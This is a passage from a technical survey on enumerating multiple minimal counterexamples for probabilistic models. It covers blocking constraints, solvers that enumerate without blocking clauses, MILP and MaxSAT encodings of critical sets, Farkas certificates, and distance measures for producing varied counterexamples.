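A solver's problem has other variables besides selectors. A MILP for a probabilistic counterexample has variables for probabilities and for the policy, and a program that converts a formula into clauses adds auxiliary variables. If a blocking constraint covered these too, a new value for any of them would count as a new solution, even if the counterexample were the same. Real-valued variables would be even harder to block, because if an encoding allows a range of values for a probability, one counterexample has infinitely many solutions, and no single linear constraint can exclude only one value from the middle of a range.

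The remedy is projection. One divides the variables into relevant ones, $V_r$, and irrelevant ones, $V_i$, and enumerates

$$\exists V_i.\; F(V_r, V_i).$$

Each assignment to the relevant variables that can be extended to a full solution counts as one result, no matter how many ways there are to extend it. For critical sets, the relevant variables are the selectors. For a trace of a lift, they might be the states of the doors and the motor, so two traces that differ only in the floor display would count as one. The loop hardly changes when results are counted this way. In *Beyond Eager Encodings* (2026), which deals with formulas that mix logic and arithmetic, the solver finds an assignment, shrinks it if the user wants partial results, and projects it onto the relevant variables.

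Morgado and colleagues show that a blocking constraint can fail when it mentions the wrong variables. Their solver attaches a relaxation variable to a constraint and drops the constraint by setting that variable to 1. One of the optimisation algorithms they tried can attach a second relaxation variable to a constraint that already has one. The solver can then satisfy a blocking clause over the first variable and still drop the same constraint by setting the second to 1. In their example, with five constraints on two numbers x and y, the solver returns {x < 1, y < 1, y ≥ 1} after the loop has blocked its subset {x < 1, y ≥ 1}.

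Checking each result against all earlier ones catches such repeats, but only after the solver has spent time finding them. On 145 hardware verification problems, with an hour allowed for each, the version that needed this check finished 92, while the others finished 144 or 145. On the 91 problems that all versions finished, it took 2,823 seconds in total, while each of the others took between 147 and 430. Morgado and colleagues attribute the gap to the repeats, although that version also encoded its counting constraints differently. They fix the problem by giving each constraint one auxiliary variable that the optimisation algorithm never duplicates and blocking on those variables, and a selector does the same job in a counterexample.

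### What the solver keeps, and what slows it down

Each search can reuse work from earlier ones. When a SAT solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies which of its choices caused it and stores a clause that forbids that combination. The solver can keep this learned clause when the loop adds a blocking clause, because the learned clause follows from the original formula and therefore from the extended one. An optimiser can also reuse its bound. If the last counterexample had two pairs, the next has at least two.

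*Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025) never restarts the solver. It searches for pairs of 10 × 10 grids of symbols, using an interface of the SAT solver CaDiCaL that calls the user's code whenever the solver finds a solution. The code adds a blocking clause and the same run continues until the solver reports that the formula with the added clauses is unsatisfiable. The paper also generates a certificate that no solution is missing, which a separate program can check. Such a certificate would be valuable for counterexamples too, because the claim that a list is complete depends on the solver's final "unsatisfiable" answer.

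Keeping every blocking clause slows the solver. After each choice, a SAT solver performs unit propagation: it looks for clauses in which every entry but one is now false, because the remaining entry must then be true. Solvers limit this work by watching only two entries of each clause, but a formula with a million blocking clauses still takes more memory and more time per choice than the original. Exact clauses do especially little to narrow the search, because each one contains every selector and so forces a value only when all the other selectors already have theirs, whereas the superset clause $\neg x_b \vee \neg x_d$ forces d out as soon as b is in. Superset blocking can still produce too many clauses, since the number of minimal counterexamples can be exponential in the size of the model.

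### Enumeration without blocking clauses

A solver can also avoid repeats by searching in a fixed order and keeping track of its position. In chronological backtracking, the solver flips its most recent choice whenever it finishes a branch, whether the branch ended in a solution or a contradiction. It never re-enters a finished branch, so it needs no blocking clause. Older solvers of this kind were weak because they listed only complete assignments and could get stuck for a long time in regions without solutions. *Disjoint Partial Enumeration without Blocking Clauses* (Spallitta, Sebastiani and Biere, 2023) combines chronological backtracking with clause learning from contradictions and a way of shrinking solutions.

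Their example is the formula $x_1 \vee x_2 \vee x_3$, which has seven complete solutions. The solver sets $x_3$, $x_2$ and $x_1$ to 1 in that order. Since $x_3 = 1$ alone satisfies the formula, the solver drops the other two assignments and reports $x_3 = 1$, which covers four solutions. It then flips $x_3$ to 0, sets $x_2$ and $x_1$ to 1 again, drops $x_1$, and reports $x_3 = 0, x_2 = 1$, which covers two more. Finally, it flips $x_2$ to 0, finds that $x_1$ must now be 1, and reports the seventh solution, $x_3 = 0, x_2 = 0, x_1 = 1$. The three results don't overlap, and the solver has stored no blocking clause.

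With this method, the solver can't restart its search, as modern SAT solvers often do to escape bad early choices, because it would lose track of which assignments it has already covered. Shrinking is also weaker. If the solver has set $x_1$ and then $x_2$ to true for the formula $x_1 \vee x_2$, it can drop $x_2$ but can't drop the earlier $x_1$ instead.

Spallitta and colleagues ran their solver, TabularAllSAT, on 1,960 formulas with a limit of 20 minutes each, and it solved 1,939. The solver BC, which uses blocking clauses, solved 1,440 when it listed complete assignments and 1,217 when it listed partial ones. The advantage comes more from avoiding blocking clauses than from TabularAllSAT's particular algorithm, since an older non-blocking solver solved 1,915 and a method that first converts the formula into a decision diagram solved 1,935. The benchmark also suits such methods because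 the researchers deliberately chose formulas with very many solutions.

A longer follow-up, *Disjoint Projected Enumeration for SAT and SMT without Blocking Clauses* (Spallitta, Sebastiani and Biere, 2024), added projection and a more thorough way of shrinking. On two harder sets of formulas, its solver finished 137 of 197 and 99 of 246. D4+ModelGraph, which compiles the formula into a diagram before listing anything, finished 165 and 113.

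An engineer usually wants the best few counterexamples first, rather than all of them in arbitrary order. Spallitta and Vardi (2026), in *Extending CDCL-based Model Enumeration with Weights*, study this case for propositional formulas. Every value of every variable has a weight, and a solution's weight is the product of the weights of its values. While the solver builds an assignment, it multiplies the weights chosen so far by the highest weights still possible for the remaining variables. If the result is below a cutoff, it abandons the branch and can also learn a clause. In one example with three variables, the weights for "true" are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, the weights for "false" are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, and the cutoff is 0.2. Any solution with the third variable false weighs at most 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.144, so the solver learns a clause requiring that variable to be true.

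Two versions of the method used the same SAT solver, one with blocking clauses and restarts and the other with chronological backtracking. When the task was to find the 50 heaviest solutions, the blocking version solved 383 of 389 formulas from probabilistic models, and the backtracking version solved 310. Backtracking did better when the task was to list every solution above a fixed weight, which could be very many. It solved 450 of 525 random formulas, while blocking solved 356.

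The plain loop also performed well in the same experiments. Spallitta and Vardi tested RC2 and MaxHS, two optimisers that find the best solution, block it and optimise again. Both solved all 389 formulas from probabilistic models, though the new blocking version was the fastest solver on 380 of them. On 39 formulas from an optimisation competition, the two optimisers solved 30 and 31, while the new solvers solved 19 and 21. Spallitta and Vardi attribute this to ties, since a cutoff removes very little when many of the best solutions have the same or nearly the same weight. A size objective produces many ties, such as the six sets of two pairs in the small MDP.

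Another advantage of explicit constraints for counterexamples is that they can exclude supersets anywhere in the search, while backtracking excludes only the branch just finished. Suppose a backtracking solver works on the small MDP, decides on d first and then on a, and drops only later choices. It divides the 42 critical sets into four parts that don't overlap, and the selectors set to 1 in them are {a, d}, {b, d}, {a} and {b, e, f}. The set {a, d} is redundant because it only adds d to {a}. The division counts the critical sets correctly, since 16 + 8 + 16 + 2 = 42, but an engineer would still have to remove {a, d} from the list.

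## How are several counterexamples computed for a probabilistic model?

For a probabilistic model, the blocking loop needs a solver that finds critical sets. A model checker can decide whether a given set is critical, but searching through all sets requires encoding the selectors, the policy and the probabilities in a single problem. Wimmer and colleagues write this problem as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). Blocking constraints can be added to it unchanged because they are linear and contain only selectors.

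### The MILP for critical sets

The first step is to delete every state that doesn't lie on a route from the initial state to an unsafe one. In the small MDP, this removes the safe ends and, as a result, the pair c. Each of the other five pairs keeps one transition: a, d and f lead to the unsafe state, b to s1, and e to s2.

The MILP has four kinds of variable:

- a selector $x_i$ for each pair i, which is 1 if i belongs to the critical set
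- a policy variable $\sigma_i$, which is 1 if the policy chooses i
- a number $p_s$ between 0 and 1 for each state s, which stands for the probability of reaching an unsafe state from s
- a number $q_{i,s'}$ for each transition, the part of that probability that comes from taking i and moving to s′

The initial state must have $p_{s_0} > \lambda$, and every unsafe state has $p_s = 1$. For any other state s and each pair i available in it, the constraints are

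$$p_s \le \sum_{j \text{ in } s} \sigma_j \le 1, \qquad p_s \le (1-\sigma_i) + \sum_{s'} q_{i,s'}, \qquad q_{i,s'} \le x_i, \qquad q_{i,s'} \le P(i,s')\,p_{s'}.$$

The policy chooses at most one pair in each state, and if it chooses none, $p_s$ is 0. The second constraint limits $p_s$ to the sum of the contributions of the chosen pair. For the other pairs, $1-\sigma_i$ is 1 and the constraint has no effect. A contribution is 0 if the pair isn't in the critical set. Otherwise it is at most the probability of the transition times the probability of reaching an unsafe state from the state the transition leads to.

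For the state s0 and the pair d in s1, this gives

$$\begin{aligned}
&p_0 > 0.3, && p_0 \le \sigma_a + \sigma_b \le 1, && p_1 \le \sigma_d + \sigma_e \le 1,\\
&p_0 \le (1-\sigma_a) + q_a, && q_a \le x_a, && q_a \le 0.4,\\
&p_0 \le (1-\sigma_b) + q_b, && q_b \le x_b, && q_b \le p_1,\\
&p_1 \le (1-\sigma_d) + q_d, && q_d \le x_d, && q_d \le 0.5.
\end{aligned}$$

If the policy chooses a, then $p_0 \le q_a \le 0.4$, so $p_0$ can exceed 0.3 as long as $x_a = 1$. If it chooses b and d, then $p_0 \le q_b \le p_1 \le q_d \le 0.5$, and $p_0$ can exceed 0.3 only if $x_b$ and $x_d$ are both 1. If $x_d = 0$, then $q_d$, $p_1$, $q_b$ and $p_0$ are all 0.

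All these constraints limit the probabilities from above. The solver can therefore set $p_0$ lower than the true probability but not higher, so whenever it gets $p_0$ above λ, the selected pairs form a critical set. Conversely, every critical set gives a solution, with its most dangerous policy and the exact probabilities as values. Wimmer and colleagues prove both directions. (The definition of a MILP allows only non-strict inequalities, so in practice $p_0 > \lambda$ becomes $p_0 \ge \lambda + \varepsilon$ for a tiny ε, and the solver overlooks violations smaller than that.)

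The objective is

$$\text{minimise } -\tfrac12\, w_{\min}\, p_{s_0} + \sum_i w_i x_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of pair i and $w_{\min}$ the smallest positive weight. If every weight is 1, the objective is 0.8 for {a}, 1.75 for {b, d} and 2.8 for {b, e, f}. The probability term only breaks ties. For example, the padded set {a, b} also has two pairs but comes to 1.8, so the solver prefers {b, d}.

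The relaxed problem, in which σ and x may be fractions, approximates the real one poorly. With $\sigma_a = \sigma_b = 0.5$, the constraints for s0 allow $p_0 = 0.5$ even though every selector is 0, so the relaxed problem allows a violation that uses no pairs. This makes it hard to prove that a solution is optimal. In experiments by Wimmer and colleagues, the solver found good solutions quickly and then spent most of its time on the proof.

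They therefore add redundant constraints, three of which matter here. The policy must choose every selected pair ($x_b \le \sigma_b$). If the policy chooses a pair that doesn't lead directly to an unsafe state, it must also choose a pair in a state that follows ($\sigma_b \le \sigma_d + \sigma_e$). It may choose a pair in a state only if it also chooses a pair that leads to that state ($\sigma_d + \sigma_e \le \sigma_b$). In the small MDP, these constraints are enough to exclude padded copies even under exact blocking.

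### Policies that go round in circles

Suppose s1 had another action, g, that leads back to s0. A policy that chooses b and g moves between s0 and s1 forever and never reaches the unsafe state. But for this policy, the constraints so far amount to $p_0 \le p_1$ and $p_1 \le p_0$, and $p_0 = p_1 = 1$ satisfies both, so the solver would return {b, g} as a counterexample with probability 1.

Wimmer and colleagues call a state problematic if an unsafe state is reachable from it but some policy avoids all unsafe states for ever. A pair is problematic if it starts in a problematic state and leads only to problematic states. Every problematic state gets a rank $r_s$ between 0 and 1, and every transition of a problematic pair gets a 0/1 flag t, with the constraints

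$$\sigma_i = \sum_{s'} t_{i,s'}, \qquad r_s < r_{s'} + (1 - t_{i,s'}).$$

If the policy chooses a problematic pair, exactly one of that pair's transitions has a flag of 1, and the rank must rise along that transition. Choosing both b and g would require $r_0 < r_1 < r_0$, which is impossible, so the solver can no longer do so. A policy may still return to an earlier state through a transition whose flag is 0, so the constraints allow for a robot that sometimes slips back to where it was.

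### Selectors for other elements

The same MILP works if a selector stands for something larger than a pair. Wimmer and colleagues attach a set of labels to each transition and give each label one selector. A transition remains only if all its labels are selected. Besides states and commands, a label can stand for a whole module or one value of a variable. If several modules are copies of each other, corresponding commands can share a label, so that the MILP selects either all of them or none.

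Using labels for commands, they analysed a protocol in which processes flip coins to reach a common decision. They had added a bug to the protocol by making a coin biased. The smallest critical set left out the command that increments a shared counter, so the protocol could go wrong without incrementing it. This suggested that the error was in the coin flip.

The choice of label also determines which counterexamples count as new under a blocking constraint. Two failures that pass through different states but use the same commands count as two counterexamples if the selectors stand for states, and as one if they stand for commands.

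### A model built from an agent's experience

Ji and Filieri apply this MILP to a model built from the recorded runs of a reinforcement-learning agent. They divide the states the agent has visited into boxes, and each box becomes one abstract state. Every visited unsafe state must lie in an unsafe box. Some safe states may lie there too, at most 5% in three of the four test environments and 15% in the fourth, a simulated Mars rover. The transition probabilities are the frequencies in the recorded runs. They merge neighbouring boxes if both are safe or both unsafe and their transition probabilities are nearly the same. This reduces one grid world from 3,200 states to 30, and the rover's continuous terrain to 149 states.

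The recorded runs limit how accurate the counterexamples can be. If 8 of 25 attempts at an action ended in an unsafe state, the model gives this outcome a probability of 0.32. This is above 0.3 even if the true probability is 0.25. An action the agent has never tried isn't in the model, so it can't occur in a counterexample, and a complete list covers only the failures in the agent's experience.

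Ji and Filieri give each transition its own selector, with the weight

$$w = 1 - \bar Q(s,a),$$

where $\bar Q(s,a)$ is the normalised Q-value of the action, averaged over the concrete states in the box. Highly rated actions are therefore cheap to include, which can put {b, e, f} first, as with the weights of 0.1 in the earlier example. All transitions of an action have the same weight, so an action with several dangerous outcomes costs more than an action with one. (Elsewhere in the paper the cost is "proportional to" $-\bar Q$. Taken literally, this would make weights negative and reward the solver for adding transitions, so $1 - \bar Q$ must be the intended version.)

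### Does the objective still give a minimal counterexample?

The printed MILP of Ji and Filieri differs from the one it is based on, by Wimmer and colleagues, in the coefficient of the probability term. Wimmer and colleagues use half the smallest positive weight and note that any positive coefficient below the smallest positive weight would work. Because a probability can't rise by more than 1, such a coefficient keeps the gain from a higher probability smaller than the weight of an unnecessary element. Ji and Filieri print the coefficient as $\tfrac12\omega_0$ and require $\omega_0$ to be greater than the *largest* weight.

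This can produce counterexamples that aren't minimal. Suppose that a leads to one unsafe state with probability 0.4 and to another with probability 0.6, so either transition alone exceeds the threshold of 0.3. Suppose also that both transitions have a weight of 0.1, because the agent values a highly, and that another transition in the model has a weight of 0.9. The coefficient is then slightly more than 0.45. The more probable transition alone gives about 0.1 − 0.45 × 0.6 = −0.17, and the two together give about 0.2 − 0.45 × 1 = −0.25, which is lower. The solver therefore returns both transitions, although one would be enough. With the original coefficient of 0.05, the values are 0.07 and 0.15, and it returns only the more probable one.

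The result is still critical, but it may be larger than necessary. Two critical sets differ in probability by less than 1 − λ, so the printed coefficient is harmless if $\tfrac12\omega_0(1-\lambda)$ is no greater than the smallest weight. For λ = 0.2, the threshold in three of the test environments, the largest weight must be at most 2.5 times the smallest. Q-value weights can easily differ by more than that.

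Zero weights can make a counterexample non-minimal, even with the original coefficient. If the normalisation maps the highest Q-value to 1, the action with that value has a weight of 0, and the solver will add its transitions whenever they raise the probability. To keep the counterexamples minimal, one can add a small constant to every weight and keep the coefficient below the smallest weight, or shrink each counterexample before blocking it.

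The original argument also has a gap when weights are fractional. If the weights are positive, the objective of Wimmer and colleagues always yields a minimal counterexample, but it yields one of lowest total weight only if different totals are far enough apart. Suppose a weighs 1, b 0.51, d 0.5, and e and f 1 each. The coefficient is 0.25, so the objective is 1 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.9 for {a} and 1.01 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.885 for {b, d}. The solver returns {b, d} although {a} is lighter. This can't happen if all weights are whole numbers and the smallest is 1, as when each command counts once. With Q-value weights, one can solve twice, first minimising the weight alone and then maximising the probability among the lightest sets.

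Ji and Filieri's loop constraints also differ, reusing the selectors instead of separate flags. As printed, the constraints require the selectors of a problematic pair's transitions to add up to 1 if the policy chooses that pair, so a counterexample can contain only one outcome of the pair. Suppose the only dangerous action in s0 leads to two states with probability 0.5 each, and in both the agent can either wait forever or take a step that is unsafe with probability 0.5. The maximum probability of reaching an unsafe state is 0.5. With only one of the two outcomes, it is 0.25, which is below the threshold, so the solver would report that no counterexample exists.

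The subscripts could also mean that all transitions of the chosen pair are selected and that the rank must rise along each one. This would rule out any policy that can return to an earlier problematic state. Restoring the separate flags solves both problems. The program used in the experiments may not follow the printed formulas exactly, and it did find several counterexamples per training phase, from an average of 6 in one environment to 21 in another.

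### Setting selectors to zero

To get a different counterexample, Ji and Filieri set the selectors of one or more previously selected elements to 0. They add these constraints in random order and stop when they reach a maximum number of counterexamples. Setting specific selectors to 0 is stricter than superset blocking, which leaves the choice of element to the solver.

In the small MDP with equal weights, the first iteration returns {a}, so the next constraint can only exclude a. The second iteration returns {b, d}. If the next constraint excludes d, the third iteration returns {b, e, f}. If it excludes b, the third iteration finds nothing, because every unsafe run without a starts with b. If the loop chooses between b and d at random, it misses {b, e, f} half of the time. With the superset constraint $x_b + x_d \le 1$, it would always find {b, e, f}.

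Setting selectors to 0 only removes solutions, so whatever the solver returns is still a critical set of the original model. It is also minimal if the weights are positive and the coefficient is small enough, for the same reason as under superset blocking.

With this change, a final answer of "no solution" shows only that every counterexample contains at least one excluded pair, not that the list is complete, as it would under superset blocking. The excluded pairs therefore form a repair. In the small MDP, the loop that misses {b, e, f} finds the repair {a, b}.

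The loop can miss many counterexamples if they share an element. Suppose b leads to a state with n dangerous actions, which gives n minimal counterexamples {b, d₁}, …, {b, dₙ}. After finding {b, dᵢ}, the loop excludes either b or dᵢ with equal probability. Excluding b rules out all the remaining counterexamples, so the loop finds a second with probability ½, a third with probability ¼, and so on. On average it finds fewer than two, however large n is. An agent's runs all begin in the same place, so its counterexamples may well share their first steps. If no two counterexamples share an element, the loop misses none.

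Ji and Filieri accept an incomplete list of counterexamples because they want only a few varied situations in which the agent can practise. A later training phase, which uses a different random order, can find counterexamples that an earlier phase missed.

### Branching over the exclusions

The loop becomes complete again if it tries every exclusion instead of picking one. After each result C, it creates a branch for each element of C, sets that element's selector to 0 in that branch, and continues the search there. This takes seven runs on the small MDP.

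| Run | Excluded pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | {a} |
| 2 | a | {b, d} |
| 3 | a, b | no solution |
| 4 | a, d | {b, e, f} |
| 5 | a, d, b | no solution |
| 6 | a, d, e | no solution |
| 7 | a, d, f | no solution |

The search finds every minimal counterexample D. In a branch that excludes no element of D, D is still a solution, so the solver returns some set C. If C is not D, it contains an element that D lacks, because D is minimal and so has no critical proper subset. D is still a solution in the branch that excludes this element. Each step excludes one more element, so the process must end, and it ends in a branch where the solver returns D.

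Reiter's algorithm for diagnosing devices builds a tree of the same kind. The branches that end without a solution give repairs: {a, b}, {a, d, e} and {a, d, f}, plus {a, b, d}, which isn't minimal. The loop can skip run 5 because {a, b} is already known to be a repair. It can also reuse an earlier counterexample instead of calling the solver, in any branch that excludes none of that counterexample's elements.

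Superset blocking finds the same list of counterexamples in only four runs, and in larger models the number of branches can grow exponentially with their depth. With a MILP, it is therefore simpler to replace the zeros with the superset constraint. Branching is useful when the solver has no selectors for such a constraint.

### Combining a MaxSAT solver with a model checker

PRISM is a probabilistic model checker whose input programs consist of commands. *Fast Debugging of PRISM Models*, by Dehnert and colleagues, searches for critical sets of commands with a MaxSAT solver and a model checker instead of a MILP solver. A MaxSAT solver satisfies all compulsory clauses and as many optional clauses as possible. With an optional clause $\neg x_i$ for every command, it returns a smallest set that the compulsory clauses allow.

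In the simplest loop of this kind, the MaxSAT solver proposes a set and the model checker computes the maximum probability within it. If the set is critical, it is a smallest counterexample among those not yet blocked, and the loop adds the superset clause. If it isn't, the loop enlarges it and adds a clause in the same way as MARCO. The small MDP might give the following sequence:

| Proposed set | Critical? | New clause |
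|---|---|---|
| ∅ | no | $x_a \vee x_b$ |
| {b} | no | $x_a \vee x_d \vee x_e$ |
| {a} | yes | $\neg x_a$ |
| {b, e} | no | $x_a \vee x_d \vee x_f$ |
| {b, d} | yes | $\neg x_b \vee \neg x_d$ |
| {b, e, f} | yes | $\neg x_b \vee \neg x_e \vee \neg x_f$ |
| no solution | | |

As with MARCO, the three failed proposals yield the three minimal repairs. Every critical set satisfies the clauses from these proposals, so the clauses stay valid after each blocking step and shorten later searches.

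The MaxSAT solver's problem leaves out the probabilities, the policy and the loops, which the model checker handles correctly by itself. This is a great advantage when a few commands generate many states. In experiments by Wimmer and colleagues, one model of a wireless network has 78 commands, 42 of them relevant to the requirement, but 96,420 states. A MILP needs variables for every relevant state and transition, while a MaxSAT solver needs little more than one variable for each of the 42 commands. This advantage disappears if the selectors stand for states or pairs. The search can also be slow when the smallest counterexample is large, because it must first rule out every smaller set and each failed proposal adds only one clause.

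### Certificates

A different MILP comes from research on certificates, which are data that let a user check a model checker's result without trusting the program. Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019), in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints*, show that such data can also reveal the critical part of a model. Their certificate that some policy reaches the unsafe state with probability above λ is a vector y with one non-negative entry per state-action pair. For the small MDP, the conditions on y are

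$$y_a + y_b + y_c \le 1, \quad y_d + y_e \le y_b, \quad y_f \le 0.8\,y_e, \quad 0.4\,y_a + 0.5\,y_d + 0.5\,y_f > 0.3.$$

One can think of $y_i$ as the expected number of times a run uses pair i. A run enters s0 once, so it leaves s0 at most once. It can't leave s1 more often than b takes it there, and e leads to s2 only 80% of the time. The left side of the last condition is the probability of ending in the unsafe state.

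The entries $y_b = y_e = 1$ and $y_f = 0.8$, with zeros elsewhere, satisfy all four conditions and give a probability of 0.4. The pairs with positive entries, b, e and f, form a critical set. Funke and colleagues prove that the pairs with positive entries in any certificate form a critical set, and that every critical set contains the pairs with positive entries in some certificate. A certificate can still include unnecessary pairs. For example, $y_a = y_b = y_d = 0.5$ gives 0.45 and describes a policy that chooses {a} or {b, d} with equal probability. Finding a smallest counterexample means finding a certificate with as many zeros as possible.

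The resulting MILP minimises the number of selectors set to 1, subject to the conditions on y and the constraints $y_i \le K x_i$, where K is an upper bound on the entries of y. It has no policy variables or ranks. Superset blocking works as before, because any certificate that satisfies the blocking constraint still marks a critical set. In the small MDP, K = 1 is enough. If a run can go round a loop a thousand times, K must be much larger, and a selector of 0.001 in the relaxed problem then allows a pair to be used once.

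In experiments with a 30-minute limit, neither this MILP nor the older one produced a set proven to be smallest for maximal probabilities, either on an MDP with 528 states or on one with 36,850. Their results were similar on the smaller model, but the older MILP found worse sets on the larger one. Two models are too few to show that the new formulation is better in general.

If we replace "> λ" with "≥ λ", the conditions on y describe a many-sided solid, and each minimal counterexample corresponds to one of its corners. In principle, listing the corners would therefore give every minimal counterexample without blocking constraints. Funke and colleagues tried this to find a smallest set, but it scaled badly with the number of states.

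They had more success with a heuristic that uses only linear programs, which have no whole-number variables and are much easier to solve. The first program minimises the sum of the entries of y. The second minimises a weighted sum, in which each positive entry $y_i$ from the first solution gets the weight $1/y_i$. This penalises small entries more heavily, so they tend to drop to 0. Entries that are already 0 get a higher weight than all the others. Further rounds improved little. On the two MDPs, each run took less than five minutes, and in most cases the sets were at least as small as the best ones found with the MILPs in half an hour.

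Such a linear program has no selectors, and no linear constraint on y can express "not both b and d", though one can express $y_b = 0$. Branching over exclusions is useful here because each branch needs only linear programs. The argument for completeness doesn't require the returned sets to be minimal. The heuristic may return a set with unnecessary pairs, and removing them before branching avoids needless branches.

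These certificates assume that every policy eventually ends in the target or in a state from which the target can't be reached. If a policy can circle forever, the usual preparation merges the states in that circle into one, which avoids the ranks but loses detail. With the extra action g in the small MDP, s0 and s1 would merge, and a counterexample through a would count s1 although it never goes there. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) deals with this problem in a more general setting, where one policy must meet several conditions at once, such as finishing a task with probability 0.9 and reaching an unsafe state with probability 0.3. The paper's tool includes either all the states in such a group or none of them, so its results for these queries may not be the smallest possible. The paper also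 gives a finer MILP, which the tool doesn't yet support.

Rounding errors can matter when a counterexample only just exceeds the threshold. Funke and colleagues checked their sets with PRISM and found deviations of less than $10^{-8}$ from the required probability in under 0.5% of cases. Baier and colleagues' tool stores probabilities as fractions and checks certificates in exact arithmetic.

Certificates can even make the completeness of a list checkable. In the branching method, every "no solution" means that the remaining model meets the requirement, and Funke and colleagues have a certificate for that as well. It assigns each state s a number $z_s$ such that, for every remaining pair i in s,

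$$z_s \ge P(i,\text{unsafe}) + \sum_{s'} P(i,s')\,z_{s'} \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_{s_0} \le \lambda,$$

where the sum leaves out the unsafe state and the safe ends. For run 3, which excludes a and b, the numbers $z_0 = 0$ and $z_1 = z_2 = 0.5$ are enough. The remaining pair in s0 is c, which ends safely. In s1, d requires at least 0.5 and e at least 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and in s2, f requires at least 0.5. A user who checks one such vector for each branch that ended without a solution, and confirms that each listed set is critical, doesn't have to trust the solver that produced the list.

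## How can the difference between counterexamples be measured and enforced?

A complete list of minimal counterexamples can have thousands of entries. An engineer with time to review only five would want them to differ as much as possible, but blocking constraints don't guarantee that. In the earlier example where b leads to a state with n dangerous actions, the first five results can all start with b and differ only in the next step.

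SAT solvers tend to produce solutions that are close to the previous one. When a modern solver has to guess a variable's value, it usually reuses the variable's last value, which keeps the search in a region it has already explored. Getting more varied counterexamples requires a measure of how different two counterexamples are and a way to make the solver take that measure into account.

### Hamming and Jaccard distance

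The Hamming distance between two sets C and D is the number of selectors with different values, which is the number of elements that belong to exactly one of the sets. The Jaccard distance is the share of their combined elements that they don't have in common:

$$d_H(C,D) = |C \setminus D| + |D \setminus C|, \qquad d_J(C,D) = 1 - \frac{|C \cap D|}{|C \cup D|}.$$

For the three minimal counterexamples of the small MDP, this gives:

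| Pair of counterexamples | Shared | Hamming distance | Jaccard distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} and {b, d} | nothing | 3 | 1 |
| {a} and {b, e, f} | nothing | 4 | 1 |
| {b, d} and {b, e, f} | b | 3 | 0.75 |

The Hamming distance from {b, d} to both {a} and {b, e, f} is 3, although {b, d} shares its first step with {b, e, f} and nothing with {a}. The problem gets worse as counterexamples get larger. Two counterexamples of 100 pairs each that share 95 pairs have a Jaccard distance of only about 0.1, but their Hamming distance is 10, so by that measure they are more different than {a} and {b, d}.

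Neither measure accounts for what the elements do. If element a had an exact duplicate a′, {a} and {a′} would have the maximum Jaccard distance of 1, and only a comparison by meaning would treat them as the same failure.

### Requiring a minimum distance

The exact form of blocking requires a Hamming distance of at least 1 from each earlier result C. Replacing the 1 by k gives a larger minimum distance, and the constraint stays linear:

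$$\sum_{i \in C} (1 - x_i) + \sum_{i \notin C} x_i \ge k.$$

A minimum Jaccard distance δ is also linear, because the size of the union is $|C| + \sum_i x_i$ minus the size of the intersection. Multiplying out gives

$$(2-\delta)\sum_{i \in C} x_i \le (1-\delta)\Big(|C| + \sum_i x_i\Big).$$

Suppose the solver minimises the number of pairs in the small MDP under a minimum Hamming distance of 2. The first two runs return {a} and {b, d}. The distance rule now excludes every two-pair set that contains a, because it differs from {a} in only one element. Of the fourteen critical sets with three pairs, four are too close to {b, d}. The other ten tie for the smallest remaining set. They are {b, e, f} and nine sets that add two pairs to a, such as {a, c, e}.

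Under the constraint, returning one of these ten sets doesn't rule out the others either, because two different sets of the same size always differ in at least two elements. The solver can return all nine padded versions of {a} first, so {b, e, f} may come anywhere from the third run to the twelfth. With k = 1, the range was from the eighth run to the twenty-first.

A larger k doesn't solve the problem. With k = 3, the first three results happen to be the three minimal counterexamples, but the fourth is again a padded version of {a}, now with three extra pairs. With k = 4, the solver can no longer return {b, d}, which is only 3 away from {a}, but it can return {b, c, d}, which is far enough away only because it includes the useless pair c. If the solver maximises the distance from {a} and ignores size, it returns {b, c, d, e, f}, which is every pair except a.

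So if distance is the only requirement, adding k irrelevant elements to any earlier counterexample makes it far enough from the original. Jaccard distance has the same weakness. If δ is 0.8, {b, e, f} is too close to {b, d}, but {b, c, e, f} is just far enough away.

Adding the superset constraint for each result removes the padded versions of that result. In the example with k = 2, the constraint $x_a \le 0$ excludes all nine ties and leaves {b, e, f}. The superset constraint can't stop the solver from padding a counterexample it hasn't returned yet, so with k = 4 the solver still returns {b, c, d} or another set of three pairs after {a}. The earlier proof that every result is minimal assumed that every subset of a permitted set satisfies the blocking constraints. This is no longer true with a minimum distance, because removing c from {b, c, d} brings the set closer to {a}. Shrinking the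 result afterwards gives {b, d}, which is minimal but violates the distance requirement.

One can avoid this by counting only the elements of C that the next set leaves out:

$$\sum_{i \in C} x_i \le |C| - k.$$

This is the superset form when k = 1. For a larger k it demands that at least k elements of C disappear, and added elements don't help to satisfy it. Every subset of a permitted set is again permitted, so the results stay minimal. But the list may be incomplete. If the engineer demands that no two counterexamples share any element, the small MDP yields {a} and {b, d}, and the search ends without {b, e, f}. (For a C with fewer than k elements, the right-hand side has to be 0.)

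### The smallest distance or the sum

With more than two results, one must also decide how to combine the distances between them. One can maximise the smallest distance between any two results, or the sum of all the distances. These objectives can lead to very different lists. Take six variables with no constraints at all, and compare two lists of four assignments:

- 000000, 000001, 111110, 111111
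- 000000, 001111, 110011, 111100

The distances in the first list are 1, 5, 6, 6, 5 and 1. In the second, all six are 4. Both sets of distances add up to 24, the highest possible sum, but the first list consists of two pairs of near-copies, so an engineer would learn little from two of its four counterexamples. The smallest distance, which is 1 in the first list and 4 in the second, is therefore the better objective for a short list, though it depends only on the closest two results and doesn't measure how the others are spread.

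Padding a counterexample with unnecessary elements can increase both objectives. In the small MDP, the smallest distance between the three minimal counterexamples is 3, and the distances sum to 10. Replacing {b, d} with {b, c, d} raises these values to 4 and 12.

Choosing all n counterexamples at once means putting n copies of the model into one optimisation problem. Choosing them one at a time, each as far as possible from the earlier ones, takes much less computation. A MILP solver can choose each new one by maximising an extra variable t, constrained to be at most the distance to each earlier counterexample.

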